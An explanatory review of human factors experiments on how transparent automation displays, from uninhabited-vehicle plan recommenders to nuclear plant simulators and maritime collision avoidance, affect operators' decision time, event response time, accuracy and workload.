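# Transparency and response time in human supervision of automation

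## What is a transparent display, and which response times are measured?

In human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, transparency means displaying an automated system's perceptions, reasoning, plans or expected outcomes to the person supervising it. These systems fly drones, run sequences in nuclear power stations, steer ships around one another, or propose plans that a commander can accept or reject. The more reliable a system is, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information when the system fails, and the harder it is to step in. Researchers call this the automation conundrum. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments on transparency as a possible remedy.

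Transparent displays slow operators down in some experiments, speed them up in others, and make no difference in still others. These results are hard to reconcile partly because "response time" refers to several intervals in this literature, and a display can lengthen one while shortening another.

### What the supervisor has to do

In six of the 17 experiments, participants responded to proposals. Some played air traffic controllers and accepted or rejected software advice for keeping aircraft apart. In another experiment, airline pilots worked as ground operators and checked the alternative landing sites that a flight planner recommended when an aircraft could not reach its destination.

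In five experiments, participants supervised automation that was already acting and intervened when necessary. For example, licensed nuclear operators ran a plant and dealt with upsets, while participants in a much simpler task watched a robot follow a track and put it back whenever it strayed. In the last six experiments, participants only watched and did not have to take over, for instance as occupants of a self-driving car or as members of an infantry squad accompanied by a robot.

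The operator's role largely determines which response times an experimenter can measure. An experimenter can time how long an operator takes to accept or reject a proposal after it arrives, or to make the first corrective action after a plant upset begins. Pure monitoring has no such start and end points, and van de Merwe and colleagues found almost no performance data from it.

One aid that makes proposals is "the Recommender", which was used in a series of Australian experiments to recommend which uninhabited vehicle or plan a person should choose. In the task that the review describes, the aid proposed two plans based on how long a vehicle would take to reach a search area, how long the search would take and how much fuel the vehicle would burn. Participants checked the plans against a set of criteria and picked the better one.

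### Seeing into and seeing through

Engineers use "transparent" in two opposite senses. In the remote control of robots, a system is transparent when the operator stops noticing it. Short delays, good feedback and an immersive display let the person handle a distant object as if nothing stood in between. This is "seeing-through" transparency. Human factors researchers usually mean "seeing-into" transparency, where the display is designed to show what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*, prefer to call the seeing-into kind "apparency", a word they credit to Sheridan and Verplank in 1978, but the older term has remained in use.

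Their main example of seeing-through design is the Boeing 737 MAX. Its larger engines sat further forward and higher on the wing than those of earlier 737s, which made it easier for pilots to pitch the nose up too steeply on take-off. Boeing added MCAS, a function that automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor measured too steep an angle. The flight crew manual did not mention MCAS, and nothing in the cockpit showed when it was active or what it was for. In two fatal accidents, a faulty sensor triggered it wrongly and the pilots fought against it.

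Automation should not always explain itself. Electronic stability control in cars corrects a loss of grip silently, and Skraaning and colleagues see little reason to show the driver how it works. They also expect that a radical seeing-into approach would almost certainly overload operators. Hiding a function saves the operator reading time in normal operation, but if the function fails, the operator has to work out during the emergency what it is doing.

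### The three SAT levels

The most widely used scheme for deciding what to display is the US Army Research Laboratory's SAT model, which Chen, Procci and colleagues proposed in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). An "agent" here is a robot or program that acts with some independence. The model draws on Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next. It sorts information about the agent along similar lines.

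- Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions.
- Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints and opportunities that it takes into account.
- Level 3 covers its projections: the predicted consequences, the likelihood of success, and the uncertainty in these predictions.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) describes several versions of a display for a simulated robotic mule that carries supplies for an infantry squad. The level 1 display showed the robot's location, resources and goal. The next version added the "motivator" behind its actions, such as saving time. Another added its expected resource use and arrival time, and the fullest version also showed how uncertain the information was.

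Endsley's levels build on one another, whereas a designer can leave out a SAT level. Chen and colleagues suggest, as an illustration rather than an experimental result, that an operator under time pressure may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome, without the reasoning level between them. They also recognized that added information could raise or lower mental effort. It gives the operator more to read, but a display that calculates the chance of success saves the operator from working it out.

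Experiments are hard to compare by SAT level because designers have not used the levels consistently. Skraaning and colleagues found the same kind of content on different levels, sometimes within a single interface. For example, the robotic mule's level 1 display already included the strongest current influence on the robot's reasoning, which looks like level 2 by the definitions above. So if "level 2" slows responses in one experiment but not in another, the participants may have been reading quite different information.

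Besides time, most experiments assess situation awareness or mental workload, both of which are hard to measure. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), operators answer factual questions, such as what the robot will do next. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), they rate their own awareness, and van de Merwe and colleagues suspect that these ratings capture confidence more than awareness. One experiment in their review used both, and found a benefit of transparency with SAGAT but none with SART. *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2024) found that adding layers of information to a navigation display did not improve all levels of situation awareness uniformly. Mental workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up. Experimenters ask for ratings,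 most often on the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), track how long participants look at the display, or add a second task and measure performance on it. A single workload score can also mislead. In one robot experiment, the NASA-TLX score rose mainly on its "physical" scale, which the experimenters attributed to the extra text that participants had to read.

### Detection information and analytical information

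A different scheme separates what a system has sensed from how it has interpreted that information. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and acting. It offers these stages as a basis for deciding which functions to automate, and how far. *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems* (Van de Merwe, 2023) uses the same stages as a guide to what a system should disclose to its supervisor.

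In *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues designed radar screens for a system that steers a ship clear of other vessels while a person supervises, possibly from shore. In their example, the supervised ship is at the centre of the screen and another vessel approaches head-on.

| Stage | What the system does | What the radar screen shows |
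|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Detects the objects around the ship | A marker and ship type for every vessel; the status of the sensors |
| Analysing information | Works out the risk | The vessel on a collision course in red; another relevant vessel in orange; the kind of encounter; the room to manoeuvre |
| Selecting a decision | Plans a manoeuvre | The track for the next three steps of six minutes each; a 12-degree turn to starboard; the intention to give way |
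| Acting | Carries out the manoeuvre | No layer of its own, since this stage involves execution only |

Detection information is what the system has sensed, here the vessels around the ship and, in other settings, an alarm or a changed value. Analytical information is what the system has inferred from this, here that the red vessel is on a collision course, that the orange one matters during the turn, and that there is free water on one side. The planned turn, which the supervisor has to judge, is separate from both and appears in all three versions of the radar screen.

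The stages do not match the SAT levels. A proposed action belongs to SAT level 1 and to the decision stage. Reasoning is at SAT level 2 and projected outcomes are at level 3, but both are analytical information. Plain detections have no SAT level of their own, and the robotic mule's display included them in level 1 with the robot's goal.

The boundary between detection and analysis is also somewhat blurred. A radar echo is a detection, but "motor vessel" is already a classification, and the radar design places some of these labels with the acquired information and some with the analysis. A rough test is whether an item could be wrong while every sensor works properly. A vessel's measured position should then be right, but a judgement that the vessel poses the greatest risk could still be mistaken, because the system may have weighed the situation badly.

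This is why analytical information could either add time or save it. A careful supervisor may want to check the information, which takes time, but it can also replace work that the supervisor would otherwise do alone. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a study of advice on avoiding collisions at sea, describes how much work that is. The navigator has to work out which of two ships must give way, and should steer that ship behind the other. The manoeuvre should leave as much distance as possible at the closest point of approach while changing speed and heading as little as possible. These aims conflict, and balancing them takes a complex mental calculation.

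For the radar screen, van de Merwe and colleagues presented the stages in reverse order because they worried that showing everything at once would overload people. A supervisor probably wants to know first whether the system can avoid the collision, so the minimum display contains the plan. The analysis comes next, for a supervisor who wants to know why, and the complete list of detected vessels comes last. Two licensed navigators reviewed the layers in a workshop, talking through five traffic situations. The ordering is supported by a sensible argument and some professional judgement, but not by measured response times.

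### Three kinds of time

Decision time runs from the presentation of a problem or proposal to the operator's choice. It includes the time spent reading the proposal and any accompanying explanation, checking, comparing, and choosing. Each extra item the operator reads lengthens decision time unless it saves work elsewhere.

Event response time is the time from a disturbance in the supervised process, such as a pump failure or a hazard appearing in a drone's path, to the operator's reaction. It excludes time the operator spent reading and understanding information before the disturbance, though that information can still affect the response time.

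Comprehension time is the time an operator needs to understand what the system is doing and why. No natural action marks its end, so an experimenter has to create one, for example by asking people to say when they have understood or to answer a question about the situation. Comprehension time also depends on how the system delivers information, since a driver cannot skim a spoken explanation. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, a study of partly automated driving, warns that too much transparency can hurt performance in time-sensitive conditions, because the system needs time to present the information and the driver needs time to process it.

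When an operator answers a proposal, the decision time normally includes the time spent understanding it. A very short decision time may mean that the operator understood quickly or agreed without trying to understand. When an operator supervises a running process, much of the understanding can happen before any event. One summary by van de Merwe and colleagues combines the two cases, grouping system prompts and proposals together as "events" and reporting on response times to both at once.

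An example with invented figures shows how far the measures can diverge. An operator on shore takes over the watch on the ship described above. With the minimum display, which shows only the plan, the operator needs 10 seconds to see that the ship will turn 12 degrees to starboard and give way. With the analysis added, the operator needs 25 seconds, because they must also take in which vessel makes the turn necessary, which other vessel limits it, and where there is room. Comprehension time is 15 seconds longer with the analysis, but the operator also understands more.

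Four minutes later, the vessel marked in orange changes course towards the planned track. The operator with the minimum display takes 5 seconds to notice, 20 seconds to work out that this vessel matters and which side is still free, and 5 seconds to order a new course, so the event response time is 30 seconds. The operator with the fuller display also takes 5 seconds to notice and 5 to give the order, but needs only 4 seconds in between, having already learned that the orange vessel limits the turn and where the free water lies, so the event response time is 14 seconds. The fuller display has lengthened comprehension time by 15 seconds and shortened event response time by 16.

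The gain depends on the four quiet minutes before the orange vessel turned. If it had turned just as the operator sat down, most of the reading would have counted toward the event response time, and the advantage would have shrunk or disappeared. The gain also depends on what the operator learned earlier still being true. If a vessel that the operator had no reason to study causes the trouble, the 25 seconds of preparation help much less. If the system had presented the turn as a proposal to accept or reject on the spot, an experimenter would have recorded the extra 15 seconds of reading as a slower decision.

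## What did experiments with recommended plans find about decision time?

Several experiments measured decision time in simulated missions for uninhabited vehicles. Software recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as the alternative, and participants chose between them. Fuller displays did not slow participants in one American experiment, but they did in a closely related one. In two later Australian experiments with the Recommender, fuller displays made participants faster.

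### Checking a recommended plan

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) used a version of the task in which a map shows two vehicles, the area to search and the path each vehicle would take. Each vehicle is scored on the time it needs to reach the area, how easily others could discover it, and the fuel it would burn, and lower scores are better. The scores have unequal weights, which change from mission to mission. On one mission, travel time counts for 20 per cent, and discoverability and fuel for 40 per cent each.

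The participant also has to correct the scores for local conditions. The map contains four hazards, such as thunderstorms, each with a letter for the score it affects and a number to add or subtract. A hazard counts only if it lies on a vehicle's path. The participant then compares the vehicles score by score and adds up the weights. In the example, the ground vehicle should get the mission because it does better on travel time and fuel, which together carry 60 per cent of the weight, while the aerial vehicle does better on discoverability, which carries 40 per cent.

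The Recommender makes the same calculation and recommends the vehicle that comes out best as Plan A. It can leave out a hazard on a vehicle's path or miscalculate the delay, for instance by adding 10 minutes for a hazard that adds 14. Only some of these errors change which vehicle comes out best. To be sure of the advice, a participant has to redo much of the arithmetic.

The American task is older and requires a different kind of checking. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department's research organisation, describes it. Participants directed uninhabited vehicles on missions for a simulated commander. Before each mission, they monitored the vehicles' positions and received four intelligence messages, two of which mattered. The software then weighed factors such as the vehicles' speed, coverage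 and capabilities, and proposed its two plans.

Plan A was wrong on three out of every eight missions because the software lacked information that the participant had, such as a change in what the commander wanted. The supporting information that the software displayed was always accurate, so a participant could go through the whole explanation, find nothing wrong with it, and still need to reject the plan because of an earlier message.

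### No added time in one experiment, slower responses in another

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had every participant complete eight missions with each of three displays. The sparsest display showed the plans without any reasons. The next added the reasons in a text box and in a "sprocket", a wheel whose wedges varied in size and colour to represent speed, coverage and the other factors. The fullest display added uncertainty. If the effect of fog on a vehicle's speed was unknown, for example, the display included a line of text about it and made the matching wedge and vehicle icon see-through.

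Decision time did not differ between the three displays and workload did not rise, but accuracy improved. By Bhaskara's figures, participants accepted good plans about 76 per cent of the time with the sparsest display, 87 per cent when it included reasons and 89 per cent when it included uncertainty as well. They rejected bad plans about 55, 67 and 81 per cent of the time. Adding uncertainty information thus raised correct acceptances by only about 2 percentage points but correct rejections by about 14, which Bhaskara interprets as a sign that it encouraged people to question the advice.

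Mercado and colleagues contrasted this result with earlier research, in which transparency had improved performance but increased workload and response times. The result is encouraging but limited. Each participant made only eight decisions per display, and people vary a good deal in how long they take to make such decisions. An experiment of this size could easily miss a delay of a second or two, so it is better evidence against a large increase in decision time than against any increase at all.

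The experiment in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) was the one that did find slower responses. Three of the paper's authors had also worked on the 2016 experiment. Participants defended a military base with a mixed team of uninhabited vehicles, using displays that ranged from a map with proposed routes to a version with the software's reasoning and uncertainties. Fuller displays again improved performance and made participants better at trusting the software when it deserved trust. Participants did not report significantly more workload with these displays, but they took longer to respond. Stowers and colleagues described the delay as small and attributed it to the extra information that participants had to process.

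*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) incorrectly lists the 2020 experiment among those in which transparency did not increase decision time. The 2020 paper's abstract reports an increase.

It is less clear which information caused the delay. An earlier chapter, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017), *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, compares the interface from the 2016 experiment with a newer one. In the newer interface, the leanest display included the software's reasoning, the middle display added projected outcomes, and the fullest also added uncertainty. The chapter reports that participants were slowest with the fullest display, and significantly slower than with the leanest. The 2020 article instead describes the leanest display as containing only basic information, without the reasoning.

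The two publications probably describe the same experiment, since they share four authors, a military project and a design with three displays. If so, they disagree about whether the baseline display included the reasoning. Bhaskara's description of the newer interface agrees with the chapter. If the chapter is right, every display showed the reasoning, so the longer decision times with some displays must have come from the projections, the uncertainty information or the combination. If the 2020 publication is right, the reasoning could also have contributed.

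The newer interface also gave participants more sentences to read. One pair of statements gave the reasoning behind the two plans, for example that one aircraft was the fastest. Another statement predicted which vehicle would arrive first. The uncertainty statement identified something unknown, such as how long a search would take, and the assumption the software used instead, such as that the search would be short. Participants who took this statement seriously had to decide whether the assumption was reasonable.

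Bhaskara also reviews experiments by Wright and colleagues in which an aid helped participants choose a route. In one, participants guided a convoy and received suggestions to change its path. Of the three displays tested, the medium one added a brief reason, such as dense fog in the area, and the fullest also gave the time of the report. Participants took about the same time to pick a route with each display. This is not very surprising, because the additions were only a few words long.

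In another pair of experiments, participants chose among three routes for a squad of soldiers on foot, trying to use as few resources as possible. One of the experiments added a robot to the squad, so participants also had to manage battery and fuel. In that experiment, they spent longer at each checkpoint when the display explained the aid's reasoning in text boxes and a bar graph, but adding a graph of the predicted effect on resources did not increase the time further. The 2017 chapter suggests the reverse for the base-defence task, where the projection added time and the reasoning did not. Bhaskara's review concludes that transparency does not appear to affect response time overall, though this experiment, which the review includes, is an exception.

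### Faster checking with the Recommender

Gegoff and colleagues found a large effect in the other direction. Their 193 participants, mostly students, each completed 120 missions with a 60-second limit per mission. Each participant used only one of two displays. Both displays had bar graphs of the Recommender's final scores and a table that labelled each vehicle "better" or "poorer" on each score. The table had taller rows for the scores that carried more weight.

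The fuller display also showed how those final scores were calculated. Above or within each bar was the symbol of any hazard the Recommender had taken into account, with the number it had added or subtracted. A green outline marked the better vehicle on each score. The Recommender was reliable on 65 per cent of missions for some participants and 90 per cent for others.

Correct decisions took 18.0 seconds on average with the leaner display and 13.5 seconds with the fuller one, a quarter less. Participants were also faster with a more reliable Recommender, taking 14.3 seconds rather than 17.2. The two effects were additive, so participants were fastest when the Recommender was reliable and the display showed how it reached its recommendations. Workload fell from 57.6 to 53.0 on a 100-point scale.

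The example of the 14-minute hazard helps to explain why the fuller display saves time. It shows more information but leaves the participant less arithmetic to do. With the leaner display, a participant sees only the final travel time. To check it, they have to find the original time on the map, work out which hazards lie on the path, add the delays and compare the total with the bar. The fuller display shows the Recommender's incorrect figure of 10 minutes beside the hazard symbol, so the participant only has to compare it with the 14 on the map. If the Recommender has left out the hazard, the symbol is missing.

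On every mission, Gegoff and colleagues asked participants to choose a plan and to say whether the Recommender's information was accurate. Even participants who could see at a glance that Plan A was right still had to check the calculation for harmless mistakes. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that people check a calculation faster when they can see it, but weaker evidence about operators who only need to choose a plan and may not want to check every number.

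The accuracy results were less uniform than the response-time results. Participants accepted good advice and judged its information correctly on 94 per cent of the relevant missions with the fuller display, compared with 88 per cent with the leaner one. The benefit was greatest when the Recommender was often wrong. The fuller display did not improve the rejection of bad advice. Among participants with the reliable Recommender, the rejection rate was 65 per cent with the fuller display and 67 per cent with the leaner one.

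### A smaller saving when participants only choose a plan

The experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues is a useful comparison because it omitted the question about accurate information, so participants only had to choose Plan A or Plan B. Each of the 131 students completed 100 missions with a lean display and 100 with a full one, in an order that varied between participants. They had 25 seconds per mission, and the Recommender gave the right advice on 75 per cent of missions.

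The lean display showed less than the one in the 2023 experiment. It had the table with larger rows for heavier weights, but no "better" or "poorer" labels and no graphs. The full display added the labels and graphs, including the hazards and the numbers. The two displays therefore differed more than before, but the reduction in decision time was much smaller. Correct decisions took 11.67 seconds with the lean display and 10.68 with the full one, about 8 per cent less. Participants accepted good advice on about 86 per cent of missions with the lean display and 91 per cent with the full one, while correct rejections rose only from 72 to 73 per cent.

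One plausible reason is that much of the 4.5 seconds participants saved in 2023 came from the extra question about accuracy. But the experiments also differed in their time limits, the Recommender's reliability, and whether the same people used both displays. No experiment has added or removed that question while keeping everything else the same.

Both experiments timed only correct decisions, which could make a display look faster than it is. If some people studied the full display for a long time and then chose the wrong plan, those missions would be left out of the average. The error rates reported for the 2024 experiment allow a rough check. Between 17 and 18 percent of decisions were wrong with the lean display, and between 13 and 14 percent with the full one. If wrong decisions with the lean display took as long as correct ones, wrong decisions with the full display would have had to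 average about 18 seconds, compared with under 11 for correct ones, to cancel out its time saving. That is possible, since running out of time also counted as a wrong answer, but it would require many very slow mistakes.

Tatasciore and colleagues also tested whether showing the Recommender's confidence helps. About half of the participants saw a label on each mission that described the Recommender as "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They learned in training that these labels meant 90 and 60 per cent confidence, and the advice was right that often. The labels made no overall difference to decision time. The full display still saved 1.25 seconds for participants without labels, but the saving for those with labels was 0.74 seconds, which was not statistically significant.

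Within the group that saw the labels, correct decisions took 12.0 seconds when the Recommender was somewhat confident and 10.3 when it was highly confident. This 1.7-second difference was larger than the one associated with all the graphs. The labels differ by one word and are almost equally long, so reading time cannot explain it. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people relied less on the advice when the label showed lower confidence, and participants did reject more of both the good and the bad advice in that case.

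However, part of this difference may come from whether people were accepting or rejecting plans. The Recommender was wrong much more often when it was only somewhat confident, so by the reported rates, rejections made up over a third of the correct decisions on those missions, compared with about 7 per cent on the highly confident ones. If rejecting a plan takes longer than accepting one, the average decision time would be higher on the somewhat confident missions even if the label didn't affect how carefully people checked. Rejections would need to take about six seconds longer to account for the whole gap.

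Fuller displays have not always made people faster or more accurate. Tatasciore and colleagues report that an experiment by Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft (2023), in which participants had other tasks to do at the same time, found more accurate decisions with the fuller display but no difference in decision time. In an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), the fuller display made participants more inclined to follow the automation. They rejected less of its bad advice and became worse at telling good advice from bad.

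### Why did the times differ?

The experiments differ in what they added to the display and in what participants had to decide.

| Experiment | What the fuller display added | What participants decided | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | Reasons as text and a wheel graphic; uncertainty as text and see-through shapes | Plan A or B | No increase |
| Stowers and colleagues | Reasoning and uncertainties by the 2020 account; projections and uncertainty by the 2017 account | Plan A or B | Longer |
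| Wright and colleagues, convoy | A short reason; the time of the report | Whether to change route | No difference |
| Wright and colleagues, squad with robot | Reasons in text boxes and a bar graph; predicted resource use | One of three routes | Longer |
| Gegoff and colleagues | Hazards and corrections on bar graphs | Plan A or B, and whether the information was accurate | 4.5 seconds shorter |
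| Tatasciore and colleagues | "Better" and "poorer" labels; bar graphs with hazards and corrections | Plan A or B | 1.0 second shorter |

Gegoff and colleagues think their result is likely due to icons and graphs, because other experiments had mostly explained the automation's reasoning in text. In the 2017 chapter, whose displays showed uncertainty in both text and graphics, Stowers and colleagues had already suggested that people might process a good graphic faster than a sentence. This idea is reasonable and fits the wordy base-defence display, but other results fit it less well. Mercado and colleagues used text alongside their wheel and found no delay, while the squad experiment included a bar graph and did find one. None of these experiments properly tested the idea by giving one group the information in sentences and another group the same information in a graph.

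The experiments also differed in whether the explanation helped people find the mistake. When the Recommender gives bad advice, the error is in its calculation, so displaying the calculation reveals it. In the American task, the explanation was accurate even when the plan was wrong. Participants had to notice that the plan conflicted with one of the intelligence messages, and they had the explanation to read in addition to making that check. This could explain why a fuller display saved time in Australia and added time in the base-defence experiment. It does not explain why Mercado and colleagues found no delay, unless their additions were too short, or the experiment too small, for a delay to show. Nobody has tested the idea by keeping the display the same and changing only the source of the errors.

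Displaying uncertainty may have caused the delay in the base-defence experiment. Mercado and colleagues displayed uncertainty without slowing people down, but the newer interface also asked participants to consider the software's assumptions and combined uncertainty with projected outcomes. The 2017 chapter reports that the display with both uncertainty and projected outcomes was the slow one, which does not separate their effects.

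The experiments also timed different work. In the Australian task, participants received the map, weights, hazards and advice for each mission together and made all their corrections while being timed, so any arithmetic the display saved them shortened the recorded time. In the American task, the messages came before the mission, so an attentive participant could have picked out the two that mattered before the plans appeared. This left less work for an explanation to save. The convoy experiment started timing when the participant acknowledged an alert, and the squad experiment timed the whole stay at a checkpoint.

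Deadlines could also affect decision time. Participants in the 2024 experiment had less than half as long per mission as those in 2023, although on average they used less than half of the time allowed. The experiments discussed here differed in too many other ways to show the effect of the deadline, but Tatasciore and Loft (2024) studied time pressure with the Recommender directly.

Practice may be just as important as the design of the display. Participants in the 2016 experiment saw eight missions with each display before it changed. Participants with the Recommender had 100 or 120 missions, with every bar and symbol in a fixed place, and found out after each mission whether they had chosen correctly. They could also earn more money for good performance, and in the 2023 experiment the feedback included their decision time. With that much practice, people may learn to read quickly a graph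 that took them a while to understand at first. Gegoff and colleagues and Tatasciore and colleagues both report average times over all missions, so a fuller display could have slowed people down at first and still led to faster decisions on average.

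## Did transparent displays speed up control-room operators?

Licensed nuclear operators responded faster to plant upsets in two simulator experiments when their displays showed what the plant's small automatic devices were doing. In a third experiment, software ran the plant's start-up by itself, and displays of its activity brought no clear benefit. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) report all three experiments in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*. The operators worked in crews in full-scope simulators, which model an entire plant.

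The plant was already running when something went wrong, so the relevant measure is event response time, not the decision time used in the experiments with recommended plans.

### Showing what individual devices are doing

A nuclear plant contains many automatic devices that act without consulting the operator. The two component experiments, as they are called here, covered five kinds. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a set of conference slides, define the same five for a simulator at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway:

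- Interlocks block actions in situations where they would be unsafe.
- Controllers regulate quantities such as temperature, pressure and power level.
- Limitations keep the plant within its predefined operating values.
- Protections do the same for values that are critical to safety.
- Programs switch groups of components on or off in a fixed order.

These devices can hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a pipe leaks and the water level in a tank begins to fall. A controller opens the supply valve a little further, and the level returns to normal. An operator who watches only the level sees nothing wrong until the valve is fully open and the controller can no longer compensate. If the display also shows what the controller is doing, the operator can notice much earlier that the valve is open wider than it should be. Skraaning and Jamieson think transparency could be a powerful remedy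 for this kind of hidden influence.

According to Van de Merwe and colleagues, the transparent interface showed automatic activity next to the component concerned and had dedicated displays for following controllers and programs in detail. In the first component experiment, its verbal feedback told operators which equipment had failed, and in the second it also told them why.

With the transparent interface, operators responded faster to both minor and major upsets. They also detected more process deviations, including alarms, and were better at reaching their goals, such as completing every step of a start-up sequence. They rated their tasks as less complex, which van de Merwe and colleagues count as lower mental workload. The review gives the direction of these results but not their size.

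The improvement in detection suggests that some of the transparent interface's benefit may have come from announcing failures rather than from showing operators how the automation worked. A message that a pump has failed helps operators notice the problem sooner, much as an alarm does. The transparent interface combined graphics, monitoring displays and messages, so comparing it with the traditional interface cannot show how much each contributed.

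Situation awareness improved only in the second component experiment. Operators rated their awareness higher when the feedback included the cause of a failure than when it named only the equipment or when they received no verbal feedback. These SART ratings may partly reflect confidence, which an explanation could well increase. The cause of a failure is analytical information, while the fact that a pump has stopped is detection information. With the cause added, operators still responded faster on the transparent interface than on the traditional one. But without the size of the gain in each experiment, it is unclear whether the explanation sped up responses, slowed them slightly, or made no difference.

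### An earlier account of the component experiments

An older paper makes the first component experiment look less convincing. *Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs* (Britt, Skjerve and colleagues, 2002) describes two closely related experiments at Halden, also with licensed operators in a full-scale simulator. One interface gave explicit graphical and verbal feedback about the automation's activity, and the other left operators to infer it. These are probably the same two experiments, since the participants, type of feedback and order of results all match.

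In their first experiment, Britt and colleagues found that the interface had no clear effect on how effectively the operators and the automation performed together, but they identified specific changes that the interface needed. They found a clear effect in their second experiment.

Skraaning (2024) reports in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* that Halden researchers later reanalysed their simulator experiments from 1997 to 2010. If the 2019 results came from this reanalysis, the faster responses in the first component experiment were found in data that had originally shown no clear overall benefit. Both findings can be true, because operators can respond sooner without improving the plant's state. But the second experiment would then be the stronger evidence for transparency, and the researchers had probably already had a chance to improve the interface it tested.

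The 2002 paper also reports that operators had to handle two types of automation malfunction, which may have favoured the transparent interface. When the controller itself is at fault, an operator can find the fault directly from a display of what the controller is doing. The Recommender experiments were similar because the aid's mistakes were in the calculation that the fuller display showed. An operator dealing with a burst pipe might gain less from the same display.

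### Software that runs the start-up

In Skraaning and Jamieson's third experiment, the agent experiment, software carried out whole procedures instead of regulating single devices. It performed a cold start-up, the long sequence that takes a plant from shutdown to producing power. Jamieson and Skraaning's slides describe a 2009 experiment that is very probably the same one. In that experiment, the software took the plant from a cold start to 50 per cent of reactor power and did basic monitoring for deviations while the plant was in a normal state. The operators had to support the software when systems failed. They were not used to automation that actively controlled a whole plant.

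With the less transparent interface, operators had to work out how the start-up was going from plant measurements. The transparent interface kept all the same information and added two displays about the software, showing which part of the sequence the software was carrying out, any alerts, the actions still to come, and a record of past and current activities.

The extra displays had no clear benefit when operators responded to upsets. Van de Merwe and colleagues report no difference in goal achievement, self-rated performance, workload or situation awareness. However, operators with the extra displays detected fewer process deviations and verified system information less often.

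Operators noticed and checked less, but this is not evidence that transparency slowed their reactions. The review reports faster responses for the two component experiments but gives no response-time result for the agent experiment. An operator who never notices a deviation may produce no response to measure, so the average time of the responses operators did make could stay the same, or even improve, while they missed more events.

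The drop in verification is harder to interpret than the drop in detection. If a display shows that the software has closed a valve, an operator may reasonably see less need to check the valve. That saves effort when the display is right. However, Skraaning's 2024 slides include failures in which the automation keeps working toward its goals without having detected a fault in the plant. A record of the software's actions would look normal, and the operator would have to use the plant's own measurements to find the fault.

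Sample size may explain part of the result. Licensed operators are hard to recruit, and van de Merwe and colleagues advise caution about the smaller experiments in their review. A small experiment could easily miss a modest benefit, but a small sample is a less convincing explanation for a decline in two related measures.

Tatasciore and colleagues list the nuclear research among expert studies that have generally found better performance with transparency. This is accurate for the component experiments but not for the agent experiment, which may be more relevant to future plants. Skraaning and colleagues describe work in the United States on computerized procedures that track the operator's place, verify that the operator has the correct component and perform calculations. One open question they list is what operators need to know about how such procedures work.

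### Why did the agent experiment turn out differently?

Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that transparency seems to bring the expected benefits for component-level automation, but that designers should be careful about extending the principle to agent-oriented automation. A plausible reason is that component-level automation is easier to interpret. A controller does a narrow job, and an operator who knows the plant can understand it at a glance. Software that runs a plant start-up follows a plan, so the operator must keep track of where it is in that plan, why it is waiting and what it will do next.

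Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest two other explanations. The separate displays may have drawn the operators' attention away from the plant, or the operators may not have had the capacity to monitor the plant and the software at the same time. The experiments changed all of these factors at once, along with some others.

| | Component experiments | Agent experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Interlocks, controllers, limitations, protections and programs | Software that carried out start-up procedures |
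| Operators' role | Run the plant and respond to upsets | Monitor the software and step in when needed |
| Where the information appeared | Next to components, on monitoring displays, and in verbal feedback | On two additional displays |
| What it covered | Activity of individual devices; failed equipment, and in the second experiment the cause | Current step, alerts, coming actions and history |
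| Measure of situation awareness | SART | Process Overview Measure |

The kind of automation cannot by itself explain the drop in detection, because both interfaces in the agent experiment used the same software and operators detected less with the extra displays. The software could explain why transparency failed to help, perhaps because its plan was hard to follow on any display. But an explanation of why the displays made detection worse must also include how operators used them, as both of van de Merwe and colleagues' suggestions do. For example, operators cannot watch the pressure in a pipe while they are reading a list of upcoming actions.

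A separate display is not always harmful, however. The component experiments still showed benefits, although they also had dedicated displays for controllers and programs. This is possibly because operators could also see automatic activity beside the components, so they needed the dedicated displays only for detail. In the agent experiment, operators could follow the software's activity only on its own displays.

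The explanation based on limited capacity also has a difficulty, because operators did not report more workload with the extra displays, as people struggling to watch two things at once might be expected to do. But they could have kept their effort constant by watching the plant less, which would leave the workload ratings unchanged and reduce the number of deviations they detected. Eye tracking could test this by showing whether operators spent less time looking at the plant's measurements as they spent more time on the new displays.

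Another version of the first explanation is that software which runs the whole plant leaves operators out of touch with it, whatever the displays show. Jamieson and Skraaning looked for this in the 2009 data. They combined several indicators, including poor task performance, loss of situation awareness, video, simulator logs and interviews. A process expert also pressed one button when a crew seemed to lose track of the plant and another when it recovered. This screening identified 17 cases in which operators were probably out of the loop and 127 in which they were in it. After plant experts examined the 17 cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that such extensive automation had not produced the decline in performance they had expected.

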